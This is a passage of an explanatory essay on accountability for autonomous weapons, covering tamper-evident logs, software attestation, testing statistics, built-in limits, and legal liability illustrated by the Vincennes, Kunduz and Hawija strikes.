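Here H is the hash function, record i is the latest entry and h(i−1) is the code for the entry before it. Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry.

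Real hash codes are too long to calculate by hand, so this invented example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous code by 31, adds a number that stands for the new record, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from h(0) = 0.

| Entry | Record | Number | Original code | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor picks up a signal | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | Software reports a 94% match | 94 | 814 | 814 |
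| 3 | Screen shows a symbol but no camera picture | 305 | 539 | 540 |
| 4 | Operator approves after four seconds | 4 | 713 | 744 |
| 5 | Munition dives | 600 | 703 | 664 |

On the day of the strike, the unit sends the last code, 703, to a court registry. A month later, someone in the unit edits entry 3 so that the operator appears to have seen a camera picture, which changes the entry's number from 305 to 306. The code for entry 3 becomes the last three digits of 31 × 814 + 306, or 540. This changes every later code in the chain, and the last one is now 664 instead of 703.

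The unit can recalculate all the codes in its own copy so that the edited log looks consistent, but it can't change the 703 in the registry. When a judge demands the log and an expert recalculates the chain, the mismatch shows that the log is not the one the unit had on the day, but not which entry changed or who changed it. If the registry had received all five codes, the expert could trace the first difference to entry 3.

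With the toy function, the unit could bring the last code back to 703 by also changing the number for entry 5 from 600 to 639. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that finding such a compensating edit would take an impractical amount of computing.

The date of the deposit matters as much as the mathematics, because if the unit waits a week before sending the code, it can rewrite the log in that time.

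An enemy may also capture a munition with its log on board. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) addressed this problem for any machine that an attacker might capture while it is out of contact. The logging method it describes has five steps.

1. The machine and a trusted computer share a secret key at the start.
2. The machine encrypts each entry and uses the key to stamp it with an authentication code.
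3. It then replaces the key with a hash of the key and destroys the old one.
4. A captor who opens the machine finds only the current key. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the captor can't read the earlier entries or forge replacements for them.
5. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can regenerate all the others and check the whole log.

This protects an armed force against its enemy. But whoever holds the first key could forge the entire log, so this protects outsiders from the armed force only if an outside body runs the trusted computer.

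Honest operators benefit from these logs too. *AUDITA* (2026) traces its design to PeerReview, an older system in which computers sign all their messages and record them in tamper-evident logs. Witnesses can use the logs to link a detected fault to the computer that caused it, and the same logs can disprove a false accusation against a computer that behaved correctly. An operator blamed for the fishing boat could likewise show that no camera picture had reached the screen.

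### What an intact log leaves open

A hash chain can reveal later changes to log entries, but not whether the entries were accurate when recorded. If the munition's receiver labels a civilian radar as a military one, the log will preserve the wrong label. Kelsey acknowledged this limit in an email reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006): "cryptographic audit logs only work if the logging machine is honest". In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) acknowledge the same limit in their signed records of AI programming work. A valid signature shows who produced a record and that it has not changed since, but the record may still be false or omit relevant facts.

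A unit can hide a strike without altering the log by switching off the recorder beforehand. Investigators can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records the unit doesn't control. Gubrud and Altmann suggest putting a second recorder on the weapon to detect a launch or shot independently. Stock records could also help, since a missing munition with no matching log entry needs an explanation.

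Entries can also go missing when the software can't keep up. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* raises the question of whether a log stays complete and fast under real load, which matters in a defence against dozens of missiles. One precaution is to make the weapon wait until the recorder confirms it has stored each entry, but this takes time that a ship's crew may not have.

Outsiders also can't tell from a log whether the operator was thinking. Approval after four seconds suggests a hurried decision, but forty seconds could mean careful study or a conversation with a colleague. Tests with planted wrong targets give better evidence of attention.

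### Which software was running?

The investigator also needs to know whether the weapon that attacked the boat was running the program the engineers had tested. Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The software maker hashes the finished program and signs the hash with a private key. Before the weapon's computer runs the program, it checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows anyone who trusts the public key that the maker approved this exact code. But an old version with a known fault also has a valid signature, so the investigator still has to find out which version was running.

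Remote attestation can establish that.

1. An inspector sends the munition a random number.
2. A protected chip, which has hashed each program as the computer loaded it, signs those hashes together with the random number.
3. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the tested version.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer. The armed force could run this exchange just before launch and put the signed reply in the strike log. The hashes would need to cover the trained model and the settings as well as the program, because someone could lower the matching threshold from 94% to 60% without changing the code.

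CSET's *AI Verification*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly suggests hashing software after an inspection so that inspectors can later confirm it hasn't changed. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that after a single inspection, the owner could quickly upload a modified version. Attestation at every launch closes much of that gap, but it still depends on the chip and its maker, and it may miss an attack that takes over the program after the computer has loaded it.

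Outsiders can know which code was running and still not know what it will do. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold a computer system to account. Most people can't read it, and even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from it. With machine learning, the code reveals even less because it contains the learning method but not the rule the system learned from its data.

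They propose a different goal, procedural regularity, which requires an authority to announce its rules beforehand and apply them consistently. One of their examples is the American diversity visa lottery, where a losing applicant may wonder whether an official interfered with the published procedure. The authority could publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the rule without revealing it, and later prove that each decision followed that rule.

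A commander could do the same for the coastal munition by committing to the search area and the matching threshold before launch. A court could later confirm that the strike stayed within both. The court might still find the threshold reckless, because, as Kroll and colleagues stress, procedural regularity doesn't make a rule a good one. They also argue that designers can achieve much more by building such tools in from the start than by adding them later. That is a reason to put record-keeping requirements in a weapon's contract rather than wait for the first inquiry.

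### Built-in limits

Unlike a log, which helps after a strike, a built-in limit can prevent one. The hardware or software stops the weapon from attacking outside a set area, after a set time, more than a set number of times, or against types of target it isn't set to attack. A tester can try to make the weapon break each limit.

| Limit | How a tester could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
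| Area | Fly the munition with an inert warhead across the boundary, then repeat with jammed or false satellite-navigation signals | Civilian boats inside the area |
| Time | Let the timer run out and then offer a target; repeat after cutting the power or resetting the clock | A boat that arrives before the time is up |
| Target type | Transmit the signals of many civilian radars | A civilian radar missing from the test |
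| Number of engagements | Offer more targets than the limit allows, restarting the computer in between | The first attack may be the wrong one |

Limits on area and time are much easier for outsiders to confirm than a limit on target type. An engineer can take a timer apart and check whether it disarms the munition. A limit on target type depends on the same recognition software whose mistakes outsiders are worried about.

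Some weapons already have built-in limits that must meet numerical standards. The 1996 protocol on landmines under the CCW requires that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates the mines, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

In Kang and colleagues' design, an organisation writes down the computers, times, types of data and responses for which its defensive software may act alone. If the software lacks current information about planned changes to the network, it can only propose actions for a person to approve. By the same logic, a munition that could no longer determine its position would not attack.

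One of their invented scenarios shows how a limit can fail even when everything else works. Defensive software sees thousands of files changing names on a server, mistakes this approved migration for an attack, and cuts the server off. The logs were complete, people could have intervened in time, and staff could restore the server, so the system passes the audit on those points. It fails on the declared limits because nobody had told the software about the migration. A commander would make a similar mistake by marking the munition's search area on a map without asking when the fishing fleet sails.

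### How many tests are enough?

A ministry may report that its munition passed every trial. How reassuring that is depends on the number of trials. Suppose the munition wrongly attacks a share p of the civilian boats it meets. If the trials are independent of each other, the chance that n of them in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians know the result as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because with a higher rate a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

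| Trials with no failure | Failure rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A hundred trials without a failure can't rule out a munition that attacks 2% of the fishing boats it meets. To show that it attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000, the ministry needs about 3,000 failure-free trials. If the munition fails once, the ministry needs about 4,700 trials in total.

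The trials have to be independent. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials by pointing the munition at the same 30 boats a hundred times each. If its mistakes depend mainly on the type of radar a boat carries, the testers learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is closer to 1 in 10.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that military AI systems may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and that their performance can degrade over time. Suppose the munition passes 3,000 trials, and then 2% of the local boats start using a new radar that wasn't in the trials and that the munition's software always mistakes for a military one. The failure rate is now at least 2%, twenty times the limit that the trials seemed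 to establish.

A software update raises the same difficulty because, strictly, the count of clean trials returns to zero. Engineers may have good reasons to think that an update doesn't affect target recognition, but an outsider who doesn't trust their judgement will want at least some of the trials repeated.

Much of this testing can be cheap, because engineers can feed thousands of recorded radar signals to the software on a bench without launching anything. Bench tests leave out the weather, the antenna and the enemy's attempts at deception, so they can supplement trials at sea but not replace them.

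Outsiders also need to know about the trials that went badly. If a ministry ran 5,000 trials and reported only the best 3,000, the results would not show how well the weapon performs. The ministry could guard against that suspicion by depositing a hash of the test plan before the first trial and a hash of the results after each one. Independent engineers with access to the data could then redo the calculation. The public would see only the final figure and would rely on those engineers.

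### USS Vincennes, 1988

The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 is a good test of how useful records are, because the ship that shot it down, the USS Vincennes, recorded its own data in detail. On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. About seven minutes later, the ship destroyed the airliner with two missiles.

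Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first public account of the Iran Airbus crash. An inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later contradicted almost every point in his account, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

| | First account | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | Between 400 and 475 mph |
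| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | Above 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Transponder | Signals of an F-14 fighter | No evidence of military signals from the airliner |

Fogarty's team relied on the ship's data tapes. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the Navy delivered the tapes by hand, under chain of custody, to its weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia. Analysts there recovered the airliner's position second by second, every button the main console operators pressed, and the information available on their displays. The investigators then fitted the crew's testimony to that timeline.

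The airliner climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, but a petty officer on the Vincennes repeatedly announced that it was descending and speeding up. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote of a "direct contradiction" between the tapes and the ship's report after the engagement. He noted that the petty officer's own display would have shown the altitude rising.

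Crew members sincerely remembered a descent that had not happened, and several supported each other's accounts. An inquiry relying only on testimony would probably have concluded that the airliner dived at the ship. The Navy was so puzzled that it sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment" as one explanation, in which a person who is certain that an attack has begun may reject information that doesn't fit.

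The tapes also helped explain why the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14. An operator's equipment had briefly picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had to adjust the equipment's range setting by hand to follow the airliner, and may have left it on the airport. The ship's main radar system recorded only the code that the control tower had assigned to Flight 655.

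But the same accurate data had not prevented the error. The captain's main air-defence adviser could have read the correct altitude on his own console, but he passed on the petty officer's reports without checking. The captain's large screens could not show altitude live. By the time the aircraft was within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

According to Crowe's review of the investigation's findings, the ship's Aegis system provided accurate data, but nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type, which still required human judgement. The investigation therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner.

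The tapes could not show whether the captain fired because of the false reports that the aircraft was descending. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal", but Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone would have decided the matter.

Navy officers led the inquiry, a Navy laboratory read the tapes, and the published report has many deletions. The findings are still fairly credible because they contradicted the crew's account and the chairman's statements. They also had outside support. While experts were still studying the tapes, a Pentagon spokesman said that another American ship (USS Sides) and the control tower in Dubai had reported that the airliner was not descending, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

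Excellent records of the airliner's path did not stop the American government from giving an inaccurate account of the Vincennes's position, which it took four years to correct. In 1988 officials said that the ship had been in international waters when it fired. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Pentagon now acknowledged it had been in Iranian territorial waters for at least part of the incident. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that the captain entered those waters against standing orders, after his helicopter reported coming under fire.

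The inquiry led to plans for better displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, but to no disciplinary action, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist had given the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary ordered him to withdraw it. In Bovens's terms, the forum received an explanation and passed judgement, but nobody on the ship faced a formal penalty.

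### The secrecy objection

Armed forces have good reasons to keep strike records secret. An enemy who learned the munition's matching threshold could adjust its radars to fall just below it, or to resemble those of fishing boats. Kroll and colleagues accept the same point about civilian systems, since tax cheats could exploit the rules for choosing whom to audit if they were published in full.

A state can answer much of this objection by keeping the record and depositing only a hash, a code that can later show whether the record was changed. In Gubrud and Altmann's design, a "glass box", a recorder whose workings are public, stores only the hash and the time. They designed it for an international treaty, but a national court or auditor could hold the hashes just as well. Altmann suggests handing over the original data once it no longer matters to the fighting, after some months and probably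 not much more than a year.

A thief who stole the codes could learn some useful information, although Altmann says otherwise. The times alone would reveal when and how often the force attacked. If a record contained only the word "approved" or "refused", the thief could also hash both words and see which code matched. Engineers can fix both problems by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it and by depositing only the last code of the chain once a day, which hides the number of strikes.

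Cryptography can sometimes prove a fact about a record without revealing the record itself. With a zero-knowledge proof, an air force might show that a strike fell inside the approved area without revealing the coordinates of either. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies this technique to secret court orders for surveillance. Judges, police and companies would publish sealed commitments to what they had done, prove that their actions were consistent, and jointly calculate totals for the public. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes a system for auditing secret records against secret rules, in which nobody can back-date an entry. Like logs, these proofs depend on accurate records. If the munition recorded the wrong position, the air force could prove that the recorded position lay inside the approved area even though the strike fell outside it.

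An even simpler option is for a state to give inspectors security clearances and let them read the records. Inspectors can replay the radar signal, question engineers and notice things that the designers of a proof hadn't thought of. The public then has to trust the inspectors, so, as with ethics boards, it matters who appoints them and whether they can demand a file. This arrangement is much harder to make work with inspectors from a rival state.

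None of these methods compels a government to open a sealed record, so a court still needs the legal power to demand it.

### Lost weapons, cost and easy measurements

A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, along with any recorder on board. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack. This works only while the munition has a link. If the enemy is jamming the link, the last entries, which would explain the strike, will be lost. Schneier and Kelsey describe a trade-off in which sending the log to safety more often leaves less for an attacker to destroy but makes the machine depend more on staying in contact. An armed force could forbid munitions to attack once they have lost their link. This would reduce the number of unexplained strikes but give up part of the military advantage of autonomy.

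Cost is a weak objection to keeping records. Altmann notes that armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, and that the extra software exists and is widely used. He expects the added cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons. Cost is a stronger objection to testing, because thousands of realistic trials at sea could be very expensive for a cheap munition that its makers improve every few weeks.

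Officials may also neglect what matters because it is harder to measure. Software can record an operator's response time, but not whether the attack was proportionate. If a ministry judges its units by response time, commanders may simply tell operators to wait ten seconds before they click.

A single numerical score can hide a weakness in human control. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) rate human control over cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five points, including the ability to override the weapon and to audit it afterwards. Under their illustrative weights, a system that gets 0.60 for override and full marks on everything else scores 0.88 overall. That clears their example threshold of 0.875, even though they would require at least 0.93 for override. They acknowledge this and say that assessors must check each part separately. A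 system gets full marks for audit if a body "outside the deploying unit" can review its logs, but that body could be another office in the same ministry.

Measurements can be useful despite this objection. In the Vincennes case, one of the main facts in dispute was the aircraft's altitude, which was easy to measure. Measurements can settle factual questions and leave the legal ones to judges, as long as nobody treats a good score as a legal verdict.

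### What exists and what is still a design

Civilian industries already have most of the parts needed for logs that outsiders can check. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that rules for cars already require end-to-end traceability of vehicle software, while drones have no equivalent requirement. It recommends tamper-evident logs of what a drone perceived, decided and did. *AUDITA* mentions a draft internet standard for hash-chained records of AI agents, which includes a mapping to the logging rules in the European Union's AI Act. The act does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

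| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Recording ship data and remotely controlled attacks | In military use |
| Hash-chained logs, signed software and remote attestation | In civilian use; little public information about weapons |
| Self-destruct and self-deactivation timers | In service in some landmines |
| Sealed deposit of strike records with an outside body | A design, which Altmann says still needs development and testing |
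| Zero-knowledge audits of secret government decisions | Research systems |
| Kang and colleagues' declared limits for defensive software | A design that its authors tried only on invented scenarios |
| Kainan and Hershman's signed records of AI programming work | A design with no reported use |

The missing part is mostly institutional, because an armed force that already records its strikes could add a hash chain with ordinary software and send one short code a day to a court or an auditor. There appears to be no public example of a force doing this.

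## What promises and records are worth in court and in public inquiries

If the coastal munition sank the fishing boat by mistake, several legal procedures could bear on the case, and each asks a different question.

| Route | Main question |
|---|---|
| Legal weapons review | Could armed forces use this weapon lawfully at all? |
| Criminal trial | Did this person commit a crime, with the necessary intent or knowledge? |
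| Claim against a state | Did the state break an international obligation? |
| Civil claim | Must the government or the manufacturer pay the families? |
| Public inquiry | What happened, and why? |

### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol has more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel, India and Iran are not among them, although the US has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974.

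Far fewer states seem to carry out such reviews. Researchers who surveyed the practice in the 2010s identified at most about twenty states with a standing procedure. The protocol doesn't require states to publish the results, and few do. The British Ministry of Defence, for example, published a guide to its procedure in 2016 but keeps the reviews private.

Reviewers consider how the armed forces normally expect to use the weapon. They don't have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully. They might therefore approve the coastal munition for attacks on air-defence radars in open country without mentioning fishing ports. If a commander later launched it beside a port, the approval would be no defence.

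Software updates make the review harder because Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but doesn't specify how much change makes an old one new. One workable answer is for reviewers to approve a range of software versions, settings, targets and surroundings, and require a fresh review of anything outside it. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule for senior reviews. A signed record of the version and settings at launch would then let a court check whether the strike stayed within the approved range.

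It is also unclear whether the article covers decision-support software. The article applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a state could argue that a program which only recommends targets is none of these, then put it into service without a legal review.

As with the Pentagon's senior reviews, a court would learn more from the review file than from the announcement that the munition had passed. If the lawyers had warned against using it near civilian shipping, a prosecutor could use the warning to show what the commander knew.

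### Criminal liability

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge for most war crimes. An operator who approves an attack on a fishing boat is guilty of attacking civilians only if they meant to attack civilians. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked this intent.

A copy of the operator's screen would be much better evidence of intent than their approval. If the screen showed only a map symbol and a 94% match, the copy would support the operator's defence. If it showed a clear picture of a crew hauling in nets, the copy could help convict them. An ethics board's earlier approval of the product would matter little in either case.

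Test results could matter more for the commander. In an invented example, trials show that the munition attacks 2% of the fishing boats it meets. If the commander sends out a swarm that will meet 100 boats, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 300 boats, the chance is about 99.8%. ICC judges have held that knowledge of a consequence means awareness that it is virtually certain. A commander who had read the trial report might meet that standard with 300 boats but probably not with 100. No international court appears to have decided whether knowing such a percentage amounts to intending an attack on civilians.

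This standard gives commanders a reason not to ask for test results, because someone who never read the report is harder to convict. Command responsibility partly removes that reason. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew, or "should have known", about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, gives the test as whether the commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information. The statute uses that wording for civilian superiors, and its test for military commanders is easier for a prosecutor to meet.

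Good procedure can help a commander in court. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges voted three to two to acquit Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader. The majority found that the trial judges had made serious errors in assessing his efforts to prevent and punish his soldiers' crimes.

Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. An autonomous weapon can't commit one, so if its operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which the commander could be responsible.

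Other laws require less than intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that a reckless attack on civilians could be a war crime, though a negligent one could not. Under American military law, a service member can be convicted of dereliction of duty without proof that anyone meant to hit civilians. According to Just Security, a prosecutor must show that the service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. A record of who had to check a target, and whether they did, would be central to such a trial.

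### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what it does.

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or could not have predicted its choices.
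3. It would be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
4. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it.

Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow compares them to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to act against their officers' wishes but not enough to carry full responsibility.

Marcus Schulzke replied in 2013 that responsibility in armed forces is always shared. A general, a planner and a weapons designer can each be held responsible for the part of the decision they controlled, such as where to use the munition or how high to set its threshold. This is a good answer to the premise about commanders, because they can decide not to launch the munition among boats even if they can't predict which boat it will attack.

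*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that in civil negligence, an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of using it, so the user can't cite that unpredictability as an excuse. The paper is mainly about commercial software, and a criminal court would need more than foreseeability.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller questioned in 2016 whether a gap in responsibility is always objectionable. Engineers build bridges to an agreed tolerance, and occasionally a sound bridge fails without anyone being at fault. If a regulator sets a demanding limit on a weapon's errors and the weapon meets it, they argue, some of the remaining deaths may likewise be nobody's fault. But drivers choose to use a bridge, whereas the fishing crew never accepted any risk from the munition. The argument also depends on measured error rates, because without them nobody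 can tell whether the weapon met its limit.

Technical evidence can close a gap that exists only because investigators lack facts. With a full log, they may find that an engineer ignored a known fault or that a commander skipped a check. But they might also find that everyone behaved reasonably and the munition still killed the crew. Sparrow's problem would then remain, along with the temptation to make the operator a "moral crumple zone". In that case, the families may do better to bring a claim against the state.

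### State responsibility

Under the rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers are organs of the state, so their decision to launch a munition counts as the state's own act even if they exceeded their orders. A government therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation.

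The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 2007 that it could find a state responsible without any individual's conviction, even for genocide. States can also pay compensation when no one has been convicted, as the US did after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. American officials had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav supply agency. The US paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million to the victims and their families.

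Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaches the rule of distinction. According to Just Security, a target must actually be a military objective, whatever the attacker believed. The US holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the rule. On the first reading, the families need to prove only that the boat was civilian and that the state attacked it. On the American reading, they also need the armed force's records to learn how it formed its belief.

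A state can refuse to hand such records over. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ asked Britain for secret naval orders about a passage through Albanian waters. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. But the court also accepted that a state may rely more freely on inference when its opponent controls the place where the evidence would be.

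There may also be no court to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent, and states are generally immune in each other's national courts. Iran sued the US at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over Iran Air Flight 655, which USS Vincennes had shot down. The court never ruled because the two states settled in 1996. The US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

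### Why good procedure can be a defence

The strongest legal argument for relying on process is the duty to take precautions in attack. That duty requires commanders to make every feasible check, so a commander who does so and still hits the wrong boat may have complied.

Courts judge those checks by what the commander could know at the time. The principle is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not pursue him as he had feared, and in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been militarily necessary. It still acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as it appeared to him, that the destruction was necessary. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

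Several states attached a version of this rule to their acceptance of Additional Protocol I, declaring that commanders must base their decisions on the information from all sources reasonably available to them. In *Galić*, the tribunal used a similar test for proportionality, asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

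Careful procedure helps a commander under these tests. A commander who obtained a recent picture, consulted a lawyer and limited the munition's search area has a real defence against a charge of failing to take precautions. A weapons review or an ethics board's advice could support that defence if it dealt with the relevant risk and the commander followed it. A perfect technical record of what happened afterwards would not make the earlier decision unreasonable.

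But commanders can't plead ignorance of something they could easily have checked, because the rule covers information that was reasonably available to them as well as information they had. The standard also varies with the circumstances, since a ship's crew with one minute to stop a missile can check less than planners who have had years to study a building.

Dividing work between people can weaken these safeguards. After the Belgrade bombing, a committee advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor not to open an investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew could not be blamed for a target others had given them, nor senior leaders for wrong information they had received from another agency. When each person reasonably relies on the step before, the original mistake can go unchecked.

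A court can accept a defence based on procedure only if it knows that someone followed the procedure in this case. A manual shows only what should have happened. Target files, dated pictures, legal advice and messages written at the time can show much of what people actually did, and officers can testify about why they made a decision. Without such documents, the judges may have only the recollections of people with a stake in the outcome.

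In the fishing boat example, a commander might claim to have checked the port's sailing times before launch. A timestamped query and a copy of the answer would support the claim, especially if an outside body already held a hash of both. A record of the munition's software could show things the commander can't supply from memory, such as whether the munition used the search area they entered.

### Civil claims in the United States

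Families could also sue for compensation, but American courts dismiss most of these cases before anyone examines the evidence. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has consented to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over many wrongs by federal employees, but it excludes claims arising in a foreign country and claims arising from combatant activities in time of war.

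The leading case is *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed all the claims, holding that the wartime exclusion applies whether or not Congress has declared war, and whether commanders chose their target wisely or by mistake. The court also protected the companies, reasoning that letting victims sue them would create a duty of care in combat that Congress had meant to exclude. The case ended without a trial on whether Aegis was defective. Later courts have disagreed about how far this protection extends to other contractors.

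Manufacturers have another defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that had to be pushed outwards and would not open against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if it can show three things.

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
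2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An ethics board's approval satisfies none of these conditions. Even a government official's signature may not be enough. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about the deaths of Navy divers, an appeals court held that the government must exercise real discretion over the design feature in question and not rubber-stamp the contractor's choice.

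Machine learning could make the defence harder to establish. If the Pentagon asks only for software that recognises radars with 95% accuracy, the contractor makes most of the choices about training data and thresholds. The families could then argue that the government never approved the feature that failed, and test reports and written warnings would be important evidence for either side. But if the strike counted as combat and a court followed *Koohi*, it could dismiss the case before the families obtained any of these documents.

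### Kunduz, 2009

When courts are closed, journalists and public inquiries may be the only ones to examine a strike. Two older cases offer useful lessons about evidence, although both involved conventional air strikes ordered by people, without autonomous weapons.

On the night of 3–4 September 2009, Taliban fighters in the Afghan province of Kunduz stole two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in a river. The German commander in the area, Colonel Georg Klein, had two American jets bomb the tankers and the people around them. An informant had told Klein's staff, who phoned him repeatedly, that only insurgents were there. Many of the dead were villagers who had come for free fuel. The death toll remains uncertain, but Germany later made payments for 91 dead and 11 injured people.

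For days afterwards, the German defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, insisted that the strike had killed only Taliban fighters. In late November the newspaper *Bild* published cockpit video and disclosed a military police report showing that the ministry had early indications of civilian deaths. The head of the armed forces and a senior official lost their posts, and Jung, who had moved to another ministry, resigned. A parliamentary committee then investigated the strike.

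Radio recordings also showed that the pilots had been wrongly told that German troops were in contact with the enemy, and that the pilots had offered to fly low over the site to scatter the crowd. The Germans refused the offer.

The same evidence helped Klein in the criminal case. German federal prosecutors closed their investigation in April 2010 because they concluded he had believed there were no civilians at the site. Abdul Hanan, whose two young sons had died, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation was inadequate. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court found no violation. It accepted that the prosecutors had enough material, including the radio recordings and the aircraft's infrared pictures, to establish Klein's state of mind.

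German civil courts rejected the families' claims too. Judges in Bonn watched the infrared video and concluded that Klein could not have told from it that the moving dots were civilians. The Federal Court of Justice later held that Germany's law on official liability did not apply to combat abroad. Senior officials had been forced out because the records showed they had misinformed the public, but the records also supported Klein's account of what he believed.

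### Hawija, 2015

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. Three weeks later the Dutch defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, told parliament that, as far as was known, Dutch forces had not been involved in civilian casualties, although her ministry already had information suggesting that they had.

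The Dutch public did not learn who had dropped the bombs until October 2019, when the newspaper *NRC* and the broadcaster NOS reported it. The following month Hennis's successor, Ank Bijleveld, admitted that Hennis had misinformed parliament. The government later appointed an independent commission led by the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, which reported in January 2025.

The strike had passed through the coalition's approval procedure, and a Dutch officer had the power to veto it. But the commission found that the Dutch relied heavily on American intelligence and had too little information of their own about the people living near the factory, who included families displaced by the war. The standard method of estimating civilian harm also did not account for secondary explosions, which caused most of the destruction. The officer therefore lacked the facts needed to use the veto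 well.

Weeks after the report, the defence ministry found a video it had believed lost, which showed the damage. The commission had wide access, yet it finished its work, nearly ten years after the strike, without this important record. If an outside body had held a list of the files from each mission, the commission could have known that the video was missing and asked where it was.

### Minab, 2026

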